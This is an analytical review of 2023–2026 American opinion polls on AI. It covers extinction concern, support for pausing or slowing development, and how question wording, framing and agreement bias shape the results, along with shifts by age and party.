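Concern about extinction dipped once the open letter was out of the news and then partly recovered, while Pew's measure of general concern stayed level after its jump in 2023. Something other than fear of extinction probably kept general concern high, because people who became less worried about extinction did not become much happier about AI.

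In a later YouGov survey that did not specify AI, 41% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, about the same share as had said so of AI. Many of them may have had AI in mind, but the similar results could also reflect a general unease about where technology is heading.

The highest recent figure comes from *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), a telephone poll released on September 30, 2026. When asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 73% of respondents said they were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%). Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

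### How much of the rise is wording

Quinnipiac's 73% is 30 points higher than the 43% YouGov found in June 2025. Quinnipiac polled fifteen months later, but it also used different wording and a different interviewing method.

The polling method probably accounts for several points of the difference. In YouGov's March 2025 poll, about 14% gave no opinion on extinction, compared with 2% in Quinnipiac's. People find it easier to tick "not sure" on a screen than to say it to an interviewer. If a similar share had no opinion in June, and those people had split like everyone else, YouGov's figure would have been about 50%.

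The wording matters more. YouGov asked whether AI "will cause the end" of humanity, while Quinnipiac asked whether it "could potentially threaten" human survival. A person can be somewhat concerned about a potential threat and still be confident that humanity will survive. Quinnipiac's question also does not specify the source of the threat. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own, so some of the 73% may have been thinking of terrorists or hostile governments.

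In summer 2023, about three-quarters of American voters believed that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports the figures as 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans, from a survey YouGov conducted for the AI Policy Institute. Just a few months earlier, another YouGov poll had found 46% concerned that AI would end the human race, about 30 points lower. The two results are not fully comparable, since the later poll covered only voters, asked about belief rather than concern, and was sponsored by an advocacy group.

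Other polls show the same pattern. Quinnipiac asked a blunter question in 2023, and 54% said AI would threaten humanity while 31% said it would help, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*. In a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in September 2026, 63% saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

| Date | What people said | Share |
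|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Concerned that AI *will* end the human race | 46% |
| 2023 | AI *will* threaten humanity rather than help it | 54% |
| Summer 2023 | AI *could* someday threaten the existence of the human race | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
| June 2025 | Concerned that AI *will* end the human race | 43% |
| May–June 2026 | Humanity is *likely* to go extinct because of AI | 27% of voters |
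| September 2026 | At least a moderate chance that AI *could* destroy humanity | 63% |
| September 2026 | Concerned that AI *could potentially* threaten human survival | 73% |

The shares tracked the wording of the question more closely than the year. The "could" questions drew 63% or more in both 2023 and 2026, and the other questions drew 54% or less.

Part of the 30-point gap may reflect a change in opinion over time. When Fox News repeated a question about AI in general in December 2025, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried, seven points more than two years earlier. But the share telling Quinnipiac that AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives hardly changed during 2026, from 55% in March to 53% in September. Differences in wording and method therefore probably explain most of the gap, and change over time probably explains no more than ten points.

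That estimate could be too low, because September 2026 was an unusual month. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes a researcher quitting the AI company Anthropic and accusing it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading American AI companies to slow down together. News like this could make people fear for human survival without changing what they expect from AI in their daily lives. YouGov could test this by asking its 2023 question again.

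"Terrified" is too strong for what the Politico poll measured. A moderate chance is well short of likely, and only 17% of respondents were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity. Roser more carefully takes Quinnipiac's 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk.

The parties differ little on that risk. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate chance of destruction, and equal shares of both groups were almost certain of it.

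### Pausing, slowing and stopping

In its first poll, in April 2023, YouGov also asked about the open letter. It told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because they feared "profound risks", then asked whether respondents would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Of those polled, 69% supported a pause and 13% opposed it.

That question included only one side of the argument, so YouGov randomly assigned people to one of three wordings when it re-tested the question. With no mention of the letter, 57% were in favor and 22% against. With the original wording, 61% were in favor and 19% against. With a version that added the critics' case, including the "enormous social and economic benefits" of AI research, 60% were in favor and 20% against.

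YouGov concludes that wording had little effect here. But each version went to only about 330 people, so a difference of less than seven points between two versions could have been due to chance. Support for the original wording had fallen by eight points in about a week, more than chance would explain. By then the letter was less recent news, and the second poll asked about it in a different context.

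Elsey and Moss tried a more neutral version. They wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, without giving the number, and that others disagreed. In their survey, 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed one and 20% were neutral. Men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause, but supporters outnumbered opponents in every group they examined. People who expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause.

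Other polls from the time show how much the results depend on the alternatives offered. In a survey by the research company Public First, included in a round-up by AI Impacts, 33% wanted to slow AI development, 11% wanted to speed it up and 39% wanted it to continue at about the same pace. When Ipsos asked people to choose the bigger risk, 75% chose unchecked development over regulation slowing AI down. In January 2024, Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* presented an argument for each side and found 47% leaning toward slower development, 24% toward faster, and 29% toward neither.

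In all of these polls, more people supported restraint than opposed it, but support rarely reached a majority when respondents could choose to continue as before or take neither side.

Pollsters later began asking about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter, surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 about AI at expert and superhuman levels. Half thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if developed without proper safeguards (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The condition about safeguards makes it much easier to agree, because even an AI enthusiast could think a powerful technology would do harm without them. Most respondents also considered the benefits of such AI good reasons to develop it.

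By September 2026, stopping AI had become a more serious proposal. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that leaders of AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown, which President Trump resisted for fear of losing ground to China. In the Politico poll that month, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough that its development should be paused outright. Among Harris voters, 58% supported a pause and 28% wanted to keep building powerful AI for its benefits. Among Trump voters, the figures were 44% and 40%.

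Support for a pause was lower in Politico's 2026 poll than in YouGov's 2023 polls, but that does not show that support fell. YouGov asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, whereas Politico asked about an outright pause, a much bigger step. No pollster seems to have repeated YouGov's question.

Fewer people choose to stop AI development when they can choose to slow it down instead. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Some people who backed a pause in the Politico poll would probably have chosen slower development if the poll had offered it.

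In the Politico poll, 63% of adults saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity and 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% saw this risk but did not back a pause. Some of them may doubt that a pause would work or fear that other countries would keep developing AI.

*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents were split over whether to slow down AI if that could mean falling behind other countries. Yet in the Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of AI innovation, while 14% put innovation first, according to *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (International Business Times, 2026). The results probably differ because losing a lead in innovation sounds less threatening than falling behind China.

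In a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, half of voters thought that the United States should use its advantage in AI to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and tough testing requirements. Another 23% preferred to build powerful AI as fast as possible to get decisively ahead of China. The first option assumed that the United States could hold back its rivals as well as itself, so voters could choose safety without giving up the American lead.

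## How question wording changes the answers

In four probability surveys from 2026, the share of Americans who were positive about AI ranged from 9% to 34%. Most of that spread comes from differences in the questions. Results can depend on which answers a question offers, what people take "AI" to mean, what information comes before the question, and people's tendency to agree with statements.

### The answers offered

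Roser's comparison of five surveys clearly shows how the answer options affect responses. All five used probability samples of adults, and the first (March) and last (October) were only seven months apart.

Pew Research Center (2026) asked its usual question about concern and excitement, with "equally concerned and excited" as the middle option. It varied the order of the other two options so that neither benefited from always coming first. Gallup asked whether AI did more good than harm, more harm than good, or equal amounts of both. Annenberg asked about AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years, with answers from "very positive" to "very negative" and "equal" in the middle. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, with no middle option. Ipsos asked whether AI was good or bad for society, on a scale from "extremely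 good" to "extremely bad".

| Survey | Positive | Middle option | No opinion | Negative | Negative, as a share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 9% | 37% | 1% | 52% | 85% |
| Gallup, May | 9% | 52% | – | 39% | 81% |
| Annenberg, June–July | 18% | 35% | 8% | 39% | 68% |
| Quinnipiac, March | 34% | None offered | 11% | 55% | 62% |
| Ipsos, October (ends of the scale only) | 2% | 81% gave another answer or none | – | 17% | 89% |

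For Pew, the last column is 52 divided by the sum of 52 and 9. The column ranges from 62% to 85%, even without Ipsos, whose figure covers only people with extreme views. The percentages would be about the same in every row if middle options attracted the same share of people from each side and the questions were otherwise alike.

Gallup and Quinnipiac asked the most similar questions. Quinnipiac offered no middle option, and 34% of answers were positive and 55% negative. Gallup offered one, and the shares were 9% and 39%. If the middle option explained the whole difference, it would have attracted about three-quarters of the optimists and fewer than a third of the pessimists. It probably explains only part, because Quinnipiac also asked about people's own lives, and Americans tend to be more positive about AI's effect there than about its effect on society.

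An NBC News poll of registered voters, published in March 2026, suggests that people with neutral feelings about AI can also split fairly evenly when asked to weigh its risks against its benefits. When asked about their feelings, 26% of voters were positive about AI, 46% were negative and 28% were neither. When the same voters were asked to weigh risks against benefits, 34% chose the benefits, 57% chose the risks and only 9% took no side. The positive share was 8 points higher on the second question and the negative share 11 points higher, so the negative share of those who took a side was nearly the same on both questions, at 64% and 63%.

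People who choose a middle option may be both excited and concerned rather than indifferent. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked about excitement and concern in separate questions and found 35% of adults at least somewhat excited and 80% at least somewhat concerned. Those shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% were both. On Pew's question, many of these people would choose "equally concerned and excited" or "more concerned than excited". Pew's 9% therefore includes only people whose excitement outweighs their concern, and the share who feel any excitement is probably several times larger.

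In all five surveys, more people are negative than positive about AI. No single figure describes how many Americans are positive, because different questions produced 9%, 18% and 34%. Whether most Americans are negative also depends on the question. Pew and Quinnipiac found that most are, but Gallup and Annenberg both found 39%.

At least one national poll found that most voters view AI favorably. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports that in a July 2026 poll of 2,011 registered voters by the research company HarrisX, 56% were favorable and 36% unfavorable. In April 2026, Fox News polled a random sample of voters and found that 61% of Democrats and 64% of independents were unfavorable. If those two groups make up a little over half of voters, their unfavorable members alone are about a third of all voters, so HarrisX's 36% would leave almost no unfavorable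 Republicans. Both polls asked for favorable or unfavorable views, so the answer options can't explain the gap. The sample or the earlier questions in the survey are more likely causes.

### What people take "AI" to mean

For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven asked 500 adults on October 30, 2025, whether they agreed that "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been thinking about when they answered.

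Most respondents had been thinking of tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Others had in mind virtual assistants, search engines, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some were imagining a future AI unlike anything they used. Answers differed more by whether respondents had considered AI's effects on society. About 64% had considered only what AI did for individuals, such as saving time or finding information. Of these, 62% agreed that the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. The other 36% had also considered social effects, such as job losses, surveillance and who receives the profits. Of these, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

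Second Raven slightly overstates the difference when it calls these answers almost exactly opposite. People thinking about themselves favored AI by six to one, while people thinking about society leaned only slightly against it. Still, the 31-point gap in agreement is far larger than chance would produce in groups of about 320 and 180 people.

Second Raven's claim that thinking about society caused the negative answers is less clear. People chose what to think about and explained their thinking only after answering, so someone who already disliked AI might bring up job losses to justify a "disagree". A framing experiment could settle this by asking a random half of the sample to think about society before answering.

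Even if the whole gap were causal, people's attention would have to shift a long way to change the national figure much. If the share thinking about society rose from 36% to 60%, calculated agreement would fall from about 51% (0.64 × 62 + 0.36 × 31) to about 43% (0.4 × 62 + 0.6 × 31).

Other polls find the same pattern when the question specifies personal or social effects instead of leaving the choice to the respondent. In a November 2025 Fox News poll, 50% of voters said AI was a good thing in day-to-day life, and 37% said it was a good thing for society (Balara, 2025, *How do voters feel about AI?*). In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, and 35% considered it that risky for the average American.

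Other wording details still matter when two polls ask about the same part of life. Quinnipiac also asked about day-to-day life. In April 2025, 38% expected AI to do more good than harm, and in March 2026, 34% did. Fox got its 50% between those dates, so a steady trend cannot explain the difference. Fox surveyed only voters, which may account for some of it. Fox also asked whether AI was good or bad, while Quinnipiac asked whether it would do more good or more harm, and "harm" may bring specific dangers to mind.

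Answers differ even more by subject. Annenberg asked about AI's likely impact on 13 areas, using the same answer options throughout.

| Area | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | 57% | 16% |
| Effectiveness of government services | 24% | 31% |
| Education and skills | 29% | 40% |
| The economy | 19% | 38% |
| Employment and jobs | 12% | 58% |
| Children's safety online | 11% | 61% |
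| Personal privacy and data security | 6% | 69% |

Medical research was the only one of the 13 areas where more people expected a positive impact than a negative one. Annenberg asked about some areas in early spring and others in summer, but a gap of a few months is very unlikely to explain such a wide range. Someone who reads "AI" and thinks of cancer research is answering a very different question from someone who thinks of data theft.

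In a pilot survey of 250 people, described in the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), some respondents mistakenly defined AI as a sentient, autonomous being. FrameWorks, which studies how to communicate about social issues, then showed each person one of five short definitions, and about 21% said their understanding had changed. The two most effective definitions made people more likely to see AI as a way of finding patterns in data and less likely to see it as conscious. FrameWorks measured understanding of AI, not support for it, but the result is a reason for caution when comparing a poll that defines AI with one that does not.

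Changing the term alone can make little difference. In the 2018 GovAI survey, people gave much the same answers whether the statement that the technology needs careful management referred to "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots", according to GovAI's *Appendix C*. That may be because too many people agreed with it for the term to change the results much. The kind of AI did affect answers, with support for developing "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform typical people at nearly all useful work, 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale than support for developing AI.

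Naming a familiar product has no clear effect. In December 2025, Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) asked whether "programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America. 41% chose good and 40% chose bad. When Fox asked about society a month earlier, the positive share was 37%, and chance could explain the four-point difference.

### Information that comes before the question

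Framing experiments give the best evidence on how information people read before a question affects their answers, because researchers randomly assign what each person reads. One of the largest effects comes from a May 2024 survey experiment with about 3,000 Americans from an opt-in panel, published in the journal *Science Communication* in 2025. A control group read only a short definition of AI. Others also read a mock news article of just over 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI. Both articles covered the same topics, including health care, jobs, public safety and education.

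Everyone then answered on seven-point scales. The negative article had two to three times as much effect as the positive one.

| Measure | After the positive article | After the negative article |
|---|---|---|
| AI's expected impact on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Benefits outweigh risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
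| Importance of federal regulation | No clear effect | +0.21 |

The negative article also reduced trust in science and made people more likely to agree that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which weakens the comparison with the control group. That group had no article, so it may have kept more careless respondents.

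Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested shorter texts on a single subject. They preregistered the experiment (recorded their hypotheses in advance) and analyzed answers from 2,142 Americans recruited through Prolific. The positive text described how AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% when combined with other policies. The negative text compared AI's possible electricity use with that of Ireland, the Netherlands and other countries. Each text cited either a scientist or a news article, and a control group read nothing.

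The control group rated AI's effect on the environment at +8.5 on average, on a scale from −100 to +100. Reading one positive paragraph raised the average by 20.5 points, and reading one negative paragraph lowered it by 29.4. The gap between those two groups was about 50 points, a quarter of the scale.

The effects were much smaller on other questions. The negative text increased support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by 5.4 points, from an average of about +42 in the control group. Support was 4.2 points lower with the positive text, but that difference could be due to chance. Citing a scientist or a news article made almost no difference.

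The negative text also lowered people's ratings of AI's impact on humanity by 10.5 points, although it covered only energy and emissions. The positive text had no clear effect on them. Brodeur and colleagues point out that the positive text was about technology for buildings, while the negative text was about AI in general, which may explain the difference. A national poll that asks about electricity use first could therefore get more negative answers to a general question about AI.

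Adding a single sentence changes the answers much less. In an earlier experiment by Brewer, Wilson and others, some people read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, while others read that it could "spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 59% among those who read the hopeful sentence, 55% among those who read the frightening one and 58% among those who read neither. Results for YouGov's three wordings of its 2023 pause question also differed by only a few points.

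These experiments measure how much a text changes opinion. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) instead tested which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the strongest and the weakest.

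Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. The result for mental health was largely due to one unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. The other two messages on that theme scored about neutral.

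According to the paper's summary, existential risk ranked lowest "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The ranking also doesn't show how many people each theme would move to act, because people had to pick a weakest message even if all four persuaded them, and the test had no control group that saw no messages. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The test is good evidence that jobs and children are stronger campaign themes than extinction, but it does not measure how much any theme changes opinion of AI.

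### The pull toward agreeing

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads them, particularly when they have no firm view or want to finish quickly. This agreement bias raises measured support for both a statement and its opposite. Suppose a pollster asks a random half of a sample whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and the other half whether its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. If 50% agree with the first statement and 65% with the second, the total is 115%, so at least 15% of people would probably have agreed with whichever statement they were asked about.

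The evidence on AI is less direct. In 2018, GovAI asked the same people whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard with China to avoid an AI arms race. The correlation between the answers was −0.05, practically zero. If people saw these as opposing policies, it would be strongly negative, because those who favored one would tend to reject the other. Agreement bias may have hidden a real conflict between the two views, but a person can also sensibly want both a strong military and an agreement with a rival.

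Agreement bias may also have made Second Raven's result more favorable. Its respondents were positive on balance, but when NBC asked voters a few months later to choose between benefits and risks, they leaned clearly toward risks. Agreement bias would produce a difference in this direction, but NBC also asked about AI in general rather than products and services, and about "risks" rather than "drawbacks". Second Raven reports that when Ipsos used the same statement in 2025, 42% took the positive side and 41% the negative side, so the format alone does not guarantee a favorable result.

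One-sided statements are common in polls by groups with a stake in the answer. Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), from a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, asked 1,800 voters in December 2025 whether they agreed that AI would eliminate or reduce job opportunities. About 69% agreed and 20% disagreed. This wording makes agreement more likely, but the result is close to Quinnipiac's in March 2026, when people could choose between fewer jobs, more jobs and not much difference, and 70% chose fewer. Agreement bias probably matters less on questions like this one, where most people already have an opinion.

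Pollsters usually correct for people's tendency to agree with statements by presenting two opposing ones and asking which is closer to their view. In Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026), for example, people choose between AI's "tremendous potential" to improve their lives and its "significant risks" to their quality of life. Respondents can't agree with both, which removes the bias but also prevents people who believe both from saying so.

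### Which effects could pass for a change in opinion

Effects on a seven-point or 200-point scale can be converted only roughly into percentages of people. In the *Science Communication* experiment, the reported significance levels and group sizes imply that answers on benefits and risks had a standard deviation of about 1.75 points, so the negative article's effect of 0.67 points was about 0.38 standard deviations. If opinion follows a bell curve, a shift of that size would turn a 50–50 split into about 65–35.

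The table uses the same method for the other results. Its estimates for Brodeur and colleagues assume five equal-sized groups and, where the published figures don't imply a standard deviation, one of about 50 points. The sentence experiment needs no conversion.

| What people read | What they then judged | Approximate effect on the share taking one side |
|---|---|---|
| A hopeful sentence rather than a frightening one | Whether to develop AI | 4 points |
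| Positive article | Whether benefits outweigh risks | 5 points |
| Negative article | Whether benefits outweigh risks | 15 points |
| Negative text on energy use | Stricter environmental rules for AI companies | 3 points |
| Negative text on energy use | AI's impact on humanity | 8 points |
| Negative text on energy use | AI's impact on the environment | 23 points |

Pew's measure of concern rose 14 points in 2023, the largest change in its series. Reading a long negative article just before the question could produce an apparent change that large. So could asking about society instead of people's own lives, which lowered the positive share by 13 points in the Fox poll. Adding or removing a middle option may have an even larger effect. The effect of a single sentence, the name of the source, or "robots" in place of "AI" would be hard to distinguish from sampling error in an ordinary poll.

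Even a trend question, which is asked in the same words each time, does not rule out all of these effects, because the questions before it may change, and so may what people take "AI" to mean. Someone who pictured a voice assistant in 2021 may picture a chatbot or a data center in 2026 and answer differently.

News coverage can also affect the public much as the mock articles affected people in the experiment. If most of the country read alarming stories in the week before a poll, a rise in concern is a real change in opinion, though perhaps a brief one. The experiments measured opinion only right after people read the texts, so they do not show how long such a change would last.

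## How national attitudes changed in 2026

Answers to most of the main trend questions about AI became more negative in 2025 and 2026. The timing varied by question, and some of the change reported in the news in 2026 had already happened in 2025.

The table gives the size of the later sample in each pair.

| Trend question | Earlier result | Later result | Change in points | Later sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
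| Gallup–Bentley: AI does more harm than good | 31%, 2025 | 39%, May 2026 | +8 | 3,270 |
| Gallup–Bentley: AI will reduce U.S. jobs over ten years | 73%, 2025 | 79%, May 2026 | +6 | 3,270 |
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in day-to-day life | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 | +11 | 1,397 |
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in education | 54%, April 2025 | 64%, March 2026 | +10 | 1,397 |
| Quinnipiac: fewer job opportunities | 56%, April 2025 | 70%, March 2026 | +14 | 1,397 |
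| YouGov: negative effects on society | 34%, December 2024 | 47%, June 2025 | +13 | 1,112 |
| Pew: fewer U.S. jobs over 20 years | 64%, 2024 | 71%, June 2026 | +7 | 3,488 |
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 50%, June 2025 | 52%, June 2026 | +2 | 3,488 |

Only the last change is small enough to be chance, though margins of error apply only loosely to YouGov's opt-in panel.

### What the repeated questions show

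In Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, pessimism about AI rose eight points after 2025, returning to about its 2023 level of 40%. The share of adults who trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, but was still higher than in 2023 or 2024.

Americans came to see AI as more capable between 2023 and 2026. The share who thought AI performs worse than people fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice, mostly because more people rated the two about equal. Adults were about as likely to call AI harmful in 2026 as in 2023, but they may have had different harms in mind.

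Quinnipiac's changes look larger, partly because more people took a side. The share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points, while the share expecting more good fell by only four, from 38% to 34% (Quinnipiac University, 2026). The share with no opinion fell by seven points, from 18% to 11%, which in net terms accounts for nearly two-thirds of the increase in those expecting more harm. Answers about education changed in much the same way.

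The "more good" share fell on both questions. If the only change had been that interviewers pressed harder for an answer, the no-opinion group could have shrunk, but the "more good" share would have risen too. Among people who gave an opinion about daily life, the share of pessimists rose from 54% to 62%.

The rise did not continue after March, since Quinnipiac's September figure for daily life was about the same.

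Answers to YouGov's question about AI's effects on society shifted even earlier. The share expecting negative effects rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025, 41% in April and 47% at the end of June. Gallup, by contrast, recorded less pessimism in 2025 than in 2023.

The choice of starting point may explain part of the conflict. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) found that 29% of Americans in March 2024 expected AI's effects on society to be positive. That share rose to 35% in December 2024, fell to 30% in March 2025 and 26% in June, then recovered to 32% in August. The December figure could reflect either a real rise in optimism or an unusually optimistic sample. Measuring from that month makes the decline in optimism look steeper than measuring from March 2024.

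In March 2026, 47% again expected AI to have negative effects on society, but YouGov (2026) had changed the answer options. The middle option, which 27% chose, was now "equally positive and negative" instead of "neither positive nor negative". The matching 47% therefore doesn't prove that opinion hadn't changed. YouGov's results on the economy don't show a rise in negative expectations in early 2026 either. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reports that 45% expected AI to affect the economy negatively in February. Around the end of May, 41% did.

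The best evidence of a later shift comes from Pew's survey of October 12–18, 2026. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports a sharp rise in the share of adults who expect AI to have a negative impact on the environment and on K-12 education over the next 20 years. More Americans also worried that AI was moving too fast. Pew included extra adults aged 18 to 29 among its 5,273 respondents to make its estimates for that group more precise.

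Answers to Pew's concern question had hardly changed by June, and the Annenberg surveys found that general views of AI were stable. Neither result contradicts the October survey, since people who were already more concerned than excited can develop new worries. The evidence is strongest on education, because Quinnipiac's telephone polling, which used different wording, had also found a ten-point rise in expected harm there by March.

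Also in October, a poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos found that 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). This doesn't show that opinion got worse, since Quinnipiac had already found a negative majority in March when it asked about daily life. Among people who took a side, 62% were negative in the Quinnipiac poll and 58% in the October poll. Because the two questions differ, the comparison doesn't show that opinion improved either.

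### Is AI moving too fast?

In 2026, most Americans said that AI was advancing or developing too fast. The share ranged from 60% in a Fox News poll to 71% in a YouGov poll.

| Survey, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, as a share of those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 17–23 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| YouGov, May 9–11 | 71% | – | 2% | – |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% |
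| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 64% | 25% | 8% | 66% |

Pew and AP-NORC found almost identical shares of respondents saying that AI was moving too fast. But 16% of Pew's respondents in February were not sure (Pew Research Center, 2026), while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. Among people who gave one, three-quarters in the Pew poll and two-thirds in the AP-NORC poll said AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC also found more people who wanted AI to develop faster.

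Opinion probably did not follow the pattern these polls show when ordered by date, a fall in May and little movement after that. YouGov's two figures differ by six points and are only about three weeks apart. YouGov describes the two questions as similar, so the wording was not the same. Pew and AP-NORC used different panels and wording.

Of these pollsters, only Pew has reported a change over time. Its February results include no earlier figure for the question, so if Pew used the same wording in October, the increase that Park reports happened within eight months. That period included September 2026, when the heads of AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown. AP-NORC's figure of 64% is from late September, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives no earlier result to compare it with.

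In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 51% of adults said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% said about as fast and 8% said not as fast. The question sounds similar to the others but measures surprise. Someone enthusiastic about AI could be surprised by the pace and pleased with it, so the 51% is not comparable to the other figures.

### Who changed

Young adults' views changed the most. In the Gallup–Bentley surveys, the share of adults aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The 2026 figure was a new high for young adults, while the share among all adults returned to an earlier level.

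People aged 18 to 29 make up about a fifth of American adults. If 30% of them and 40% of all adults were pessimistic in 2023, then about 42.5% of people aged 30 and over were pessimistic that year (0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 42.5 = 40). The same calculation gives about 30% for the older group in 2025 and 37% in 2026, so older adults were still less pessimistic in 2026 than in 2023.

Older adults moved in the same direction as young adults from 2025 to 2026, by about seven points compared with 11. They outnumber young adults four to one, so they account for roughly three-quarters of the national rise in that year. Stories about disillusioned young people cover the group whose views changed most sharply, but most of the people who changed their views were older.

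Pew also found that concern rose much faster among young adults than among the public as a whole between June 2025 and June 2026. In February 2026, young adults were also the age group most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. Older adults were more unsure, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact* (2026), and this explains part of the gap.

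Medicine is the area where Americans tend to expect the most from AI. Even there, young adults have become more pessimistic since 2022, and the public overall is split on whether AI in health and medicine would make patients better or worse off, according to Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*.

YouGov's poll from the end of May 2026 found younger adults more hopeful than older ones, which conflicts with Pew's and Gallup's results. Among adults under 45, 45% expected AI to affect them personally for the better and 32% for the worse, compared with 31% and 38% of people aged 45 and over. The age bands may explain some of the conflict, since YouGov's younger group includes people in their thirties and early forties, who could be more hopeful than people in their twenties. Pew's and Gallup's results are more trustworthy because YouGov uses an opt-in panel,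 and such panels are least reliable for young adults.

In a March Quinnipiac poll, Generation Z (born from 1997 to 2008) and baby boomers were about equally likely to be very concerned about AI, at 35% and 39%. But Generation Z was more likely to expect AI to reduce job opportunities (81%) than baby boomers (66%) or people born before 1946 (57%).

On Pew's concern question, Democrats also moved relative to Republicans. Liberals and conservatives have diverged much more, over a longer period, on the risk of extinction. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The one-point drop among conservatives could be chance.

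Single polls from 2026 show gaps of similar size.

| Survey, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March: very concerned about AI | 49% | 28% | 21 |
| YouGov, May–June: AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| YouGov, September: the risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AP-NORC, September: AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 |

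The third row comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The gap on pace was 5 points around the end of May and 22 points in late September, but the two polls aren't directly comparable. AP-NORC asked specifically about AI in the United States, which might have made respondents think of competition with China. It also used a probability sample, while YouGov used an opt-in panel. Either difference could account for some of the 17-point increase. Some Republicans may also have followed President Trump, who opposed a slowdown in September.

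The parties still agree on a good deal. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans told AP-NORC that the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting American workers and promoting innovation. They differed more over environmental harm and competition with other countries. The share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026, the largest decline Gallup found in any political group, though Republicans remained the most trusting.

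### AI as an issue priority

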